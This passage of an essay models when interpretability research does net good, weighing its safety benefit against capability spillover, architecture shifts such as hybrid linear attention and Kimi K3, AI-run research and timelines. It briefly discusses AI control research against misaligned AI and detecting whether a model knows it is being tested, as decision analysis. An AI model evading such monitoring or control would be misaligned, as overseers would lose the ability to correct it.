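| 0.8 | 8.4 | 5.64 | 2.76 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.56 | −0.96 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.2 | −2.2 |

The net value reaches zero at a $q$ of about 0.35. More generally, when $S$ is larger than $C$, a shift can reverse the sign only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{S}{C}$$

In the example, $b/a$ is 3.5 and $S/C$ is about 1.7. If $a$ were 0.42 or higher, no value of $q$ would make the research harmful on balance.

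The main reason to expect $b$ to be larger than $a$ is that designers can try a half-right idea and keep it if the model improves, as they did with H3, while a safety auditor has to know whether the idea is right. That seems plausible for broad findings about what a language model needs to be able to do. For methods, the gap is probably much smaller, since most of them have worked on new architectures, and $a$ could even be larger than $b$. For example, a procedure for detecting whether a model knows it is being tested would be useful on almost any system but probably wouldn't make one much more powerful.

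### Adding timelines

The chance $q$ also depends on how much time is left. If shifts happen at random, at an average rate of $r$ per year, the chance of having none in the next $T$ years is

$$q = e^{-rT}$$

At a rate of 0.1, or one shift per decade on average, $q$ is 0.74 after three years and 0.22 after fifteen. With the numbers from the table, the net value is about 2.4 if the dangerous systems are three years away and −0.8 if they are fifteen years away. It reaches zero at just over ten years.

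Few people are certain of a date, so they should average $q$ over the dates they consider possible, weighted by probability, rather than use the average date. Someone who thinks three years and fifteen years are equally likely would get an average $q$ of 0.48 and a net value of 0.79. Using the average date of nine years would give only 0.32. In this model, uncertainty about timelines therefore slightly favours the research.

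### The argument about superposition

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had already argued that timelines can determine whether interpretability work does more good than harm, at least for work on superposition, where features share neurons. A general solution to superposition would let researchers reliably list a model's features. The commenter expected this to help alignment a lot in the short term, but thought the overall effect would be worse the further off AGI was, eventually becoming harmful.

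The comment gives no reason, but its author also thought that capabilities research is easier and has more people, which may explain the view. If AGI is near, safety researchers can use the solution on existing models, while capabilities researchers have little time to build better models with it. If AGI is far off, that larger group has years to do so.

Limited transfer adds little to this argument. Superposition appears in both image networks and language models, so a general solution to it is one of the results most likely to carry over to a new architecture. Its $a$ should be high, perhaps as high as its $b$, in which case a shift can't change the sign. The argument works only if $C$ grows with time. If $S$ stays at 10, everything transfers, and $C$ starts at 0 and increases by 1 each year, the net value is 7 after three years and −5 after fifteen.

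But safety researchers would have those extra years too, so $S$ should also grow. The argument works only if capabilities researchers would use the time better than safety researchers, and nobody in the discussion gave much evidence that they would. Another participant pointed out that people who doubt interpretability has done anything impressive for safety should be equally doubtful that it will do much for capabilities.

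### Early harm and late benefit

The model assumes that benefit and harm both wait for the dangerous systems. Spillover can happen much sooner. The paper on induction heads and the H3 paper that drew on it both came out in 2022, while transformers were still the standard design. If the harm is always done before any shift, all of it counts:

$$V = S\,[q + (1-q)a] - C$$

The net value now reaches zero at $q = 0.5$, which at a rate of 0.1 corresponds to about seven years instead of ten. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because many early improvements stop helping once models get larger.

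Much of the safety benefit may also come late. Amodei writes that dealing with the risks of misaligned AI will require seeing inside models much more clearly than researchers can today. Suppose the benefit builds up gradually, so that it is small at first and approaches 10 over time:

$$S(T) = 10\,(1 - e^{-T/3})$$

With the original formula for everything else, the results are as follows:

| Years left | Benefit if everything transferred | Net value |
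|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 9.9 | −0.8 |

The research is now worth doing only if the dangerous systems are between about four and nine years away. The constants are invented, so the exact window isn't meaningful. But if the tools aren't ready in time, it is no longer true that interpretability looks better the sooner advanced AI arrives. Some tools are ready already, such as the steering vector that Anthropic's researchers used to audit Sonnet 4.5, so the table probably understates the value of the research if dangerous systems arrive early.

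Spillover could also make shifts more frequent, since insights from one architecture can help people design the next. At ten years, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.12 lowers the net value from 0.08 to −0.33.

The formula gives a misleading result when spillover makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. If they arrived in nine years instead of ten, the net value would rise from 0.08 to 0.32, because a shift would have less time to happen. That increase leaves out the harm of losing a year of preparation, so anyone using the model has to include that loss in $C$.

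### How fast architectures have changed

For years after the transformer appeared in 2017, attempts to replace its attention mechanism with something that needed less computation had little success. In mid-2023, Gwern, a writer who catalogues these attempts, concluded that no variant had displaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* likewise considered architectures like H3 unlikely to become the state of the art.

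That judgement now looks less certain. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Liu et al., October 2025) presented a hybrid that beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, which the paper describes as a first. The hybrid's main component, Kimi Delta Attention, is a form of linear attention. It keeps a fixed-size memory (*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*), so it resembles H3 and Mamba more than ordinary attention.

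Nine months later, the same component was in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that when the model was released in July, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol among the models tested. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with full attention.

Other developers have made similar choices. *LLM 研究论文* (traeai, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super uses Mamba-2 layers and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 uses Gated DeltaNet, and it calls such hybrids a fairly popular development this year. Like earlier hybrids, these models keep some full attention to help with recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies recall as a common weakness of purely linear models.

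Lynskey notes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model and then went back to ordinary attention in M2. A reader commenting on Raschka's survey of early 2026 models was struck that MiniMax's M2.5 still used ordinary attention while so many others were moving to hybrids.

Kimi K3 also changes something that matters more to interpretability than attention does. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads the sum of everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream. K3 has what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals, which let each layer choose how much to draw on different earlier layers. Roughly,

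$$h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} o_i \quad\text{becomes}\quad h_\ell = \sum_{i<\ell} w_{i\ell}\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is what layer $i$ wrote and $w_{i\ell}$ is the weight that layer $\ell$ gives it. Researchers could probably still separate the contributions by recording the weights. But if the weights depend on the text, patching one layer's output could change what later layers read from all the others, much as it can change the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. The logit lens would also need rethinking, since there would no longer be one running total to decode. Most of the tools that worked on Mamba relied on that total, so they need testing on K3 before anyone assumes they still work.

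Most of this evidence comes from models with public weights, because companies rarely publish the designs of their closed models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast the best models advance, but a closed model might use a quite different design.

Whether any of this counts as a shift depends partly on definition. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka regards Kimi Linear as a transformer with state-space components and Granite 4.0 as a state-space model with transformer components, but acknowledges that both could go in one category. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* put the chance at 51%. The market's definition of a transformer includes linear attention, so K3 would qualify even though most of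 its layers have no ordinary attention weights to inspect.

Forecasts for the near term favour transformers more strongly, but they disagree. The 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which concerns a wager on much the same question, gave 64%. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's Sam Altman expects someone to eventually find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs.

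If we count the spread of hybrids as one shift in nine years, the rate is about 0.11 per year, close to the illustrative 0.1. If we count mixture-of-experts layers, linear attention and Attention Residuals as three separate shifts, the rate is about 0.33. The higher rate applies to a tool that each of these changes would break, and the lower rate to a tool that only needs to save and overwrite activations. So it makes more sense to estimate $r$ for a particular finding or method than for interpretability as a whole.

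These rates also leave out changes in training, which may invalidate more findings than changes in architecture do. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because researchers seemed likely to switch from looking for new architectures to working on reinforcement learning. If that happens, transformers could stay in use while much of what researchers know about them goes out of date.

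### When AI does the research

Past rates may also be a poor guide if AI systems do more of the research. Kimi K3 provides some evidence of this, since an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization late in its development. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a network's operations on a chip, and a new kind of layer needs fast ones before it can compete with attention.

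Moonshot AI also tested K3 on kernels for its own new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Each model tested had up to 24 hours to profile, rewrite and time the code, and K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5. In another project, K3 wrote a compiler for GPU programs that could train a small language model from start to finish. It also spent 48 hours designing a chip for a tiny model with its own architecture, though the chip has run only in simulation.

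None of these tasks involved inventing an architecture, but they make it easier to switch to a new one. The difficulty of switching has helped to protect the transformer from competing designs. If developers can get fast code for an unfamiliar design in a day, they can try many more designs.

Suppose AI-run research raised the rate of shifts from 0.1 to 0.5 per year. Over three years, $q$ would then be 0.22, the same as over fifteen years at the old rate, because $q$ depends on the expected number of shifts, $rT$. A short timeline can therefore expose interpretability research to as many expected shifts as a long one.

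The original formula treats several shifts as if they were one. If each shift instead leaves a share $a$ of whatever benefit remained and a share $b$ of the harm, averaging over the possible numbers of shifts gives

$$V = S\,e^{-(1-a)rT} - C\,e^{-(1-b)rT}$$

and the sign changes when

$$rT = \frac{\ln(S/C)}{b-a}$$

With the earlier numbers, this happens at about 1.0 expected shifts, whether they take ten years or two.

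People have different reasons for expecting dangerous AI soon. Someone who thinks today's designs only need more computing power should expect few changes in architecture, so detailed knowledge of current models looks valuable. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up their own development should be much less confident that this knowledge will last, even if both people expect dangerous AI by the same date.

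Automation could also help interpretability. If AI assistants reran old experiments on each new architecture, $a$ might rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the sign wouldn't change until about 2.6 expected shifts. But someone would still have to check that the results were valid, which may be harder to speed up than running the experiments.

### What to work on

Timelines affect the choice between projects even if spillover does no harm. For example, a specialized project might have a benefit of 10, of which 10% survives a shift, and a general one a benefit of 5, of which 70% survives. The specialized project is better when $q$ is above one third. The general project becomes better after about eleven years at a rate of 0.1 per year, or after a little over two years at a rate of 0.5.

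| Situation | Research that becomes more valuable | Research that becomes less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI soon, on roughly today's design | Probes, audits and monitors for current models, including hybrids | Theory that needs a decade to pay off |
| Dangerous AI soon, after several AI-driven shifts | Automated reruns, test models with known workings, behavioural tests | Detailed feature catalogues for one model |
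| Dangerous AI later, after slow change | General methods, and theory about what different networks learn | Circuits specific to one architecture |

If dangerous AI is near, researchers also have to consider whether a project will be ready in time. That favours simple tools such as probes and steering vectors over reverse-engineering a whole model, even if reverse-engineering would eventually be much more valuable. Work on superposition belongs in all three rows if it produces usable tools along the way.

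Longer timelines give more reason to worry about spillover. The commenter who made the superposition argument also worried about research that locates optimization algorithms inside networks. They expected it to help alignment considerably but capabilities even more, and wanted researchers to share it only with labs' alignment teams and trusted outsiders.

Another participant proposed keeping spillover low by developing systems that are easy to interpret and quite unlike the leading ones, so that advances in them would do little to improve the leading systems. This participant had been applying spectral methods, which extract structure from the eigenvectors of a matrix, to problems in cryptography and graph theory, but didn't know how to build a many-layered model with them or how to replace deep neural networks.

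This lowers $b$, but it also lowers $a$ unless developers eventually adopt the interpretable systems. Someone who replied in the thread supported the approach but pointed out that it would almost certainly be slower, and so irrelevant if everyone else kept taking the faster route. The participant hoped spectral methods would become competitive enough for developers to choose them. In that case, progress on them would also advance capabilities.

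### When the inputs are only ranges

All these calculations treat the inputs as single numbers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that such precision is unjustified when a choice could affect the whole future, because people can't conceive of many of the relevant outcomes and can describe the rest only coarsely. On this view, an action has a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. It is better than another action only if its expected value is higher under every one of those ways. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* had earlier discussed this rule, called maximality, as a problem for effective altruists' priorities.

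DiGiovanni applies the rule to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. In one example, the research lowers the chance of a future run by rogue AIs by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of one run by benevolent people by 1 point. DiGiovanni values the rogue future at 0.7. The research then does good (0.0058) if the benevolent future is worth 2.0, but harm (−0.0122) if it is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni deliberately invented these numbers because DiGiovanni thinks nobody has grounds for choosing more precise ones.

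The same thing happens here if we know only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The net value then lies between −0.96 and 2.76, and the maximality rule doesn't determine whether the research is better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni also doesn't accept that unknown effects can be assumed to cancel out. *Cluelessness* (2026) argues that discovering a new effect should change people's estimates of those they haven't yet discovered, which breaks the symmetry. This applies only to reasons based on an action's total consequences for everyone, so people can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

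Magnus Vinding's reply, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), objects that the rule is too abrupt. An action could look excellent on nearly every estimate and very slightly harmful on one, and the rule would treat the case as completely undecided. Vinding suggests that being better should come in degrees. One simple measure uses the lowest and highest expected values, $L$ and $H$, when they lie on either side of zero:

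$$D = \frac{H + L}{H - L}$$

$D$ runs from −1 (entirely worse than doing nothing) to 1 (entirely better). For a range of −0.96 to 2.76, $D$ is 0.48, which is a moderate case for the research. Vinding offers this measure only as an example and thinks better ones may exist.

The measure's weakness is that it depends entirely on the ends of the range. If $C$ could be anything from 6 to 10, the lowest net value drops to −4.0 and $D$ becomes −0.18. The verdict then reverses because of a judgement about $C$ that nobody can make with confidence. DiGiovanni raised essentially this objection in the comments on Vinding's essay, arguing that the endpoints may be too vague to compare. Vinding agreed that some cases would remain unclear, but expected far fewer than under the maximality rule.

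The dispute matters less for projects with little spillover. If $C$ is at most 1 and the other inputs stay as before, the net value is at least 2.84 for any $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8, which satisfies even the maximality rule within the model. DiGiovanni would still object that the model leaves out too much. For example, safety research might make AI companies complacent even if nobody used its findings to build a better AI model.
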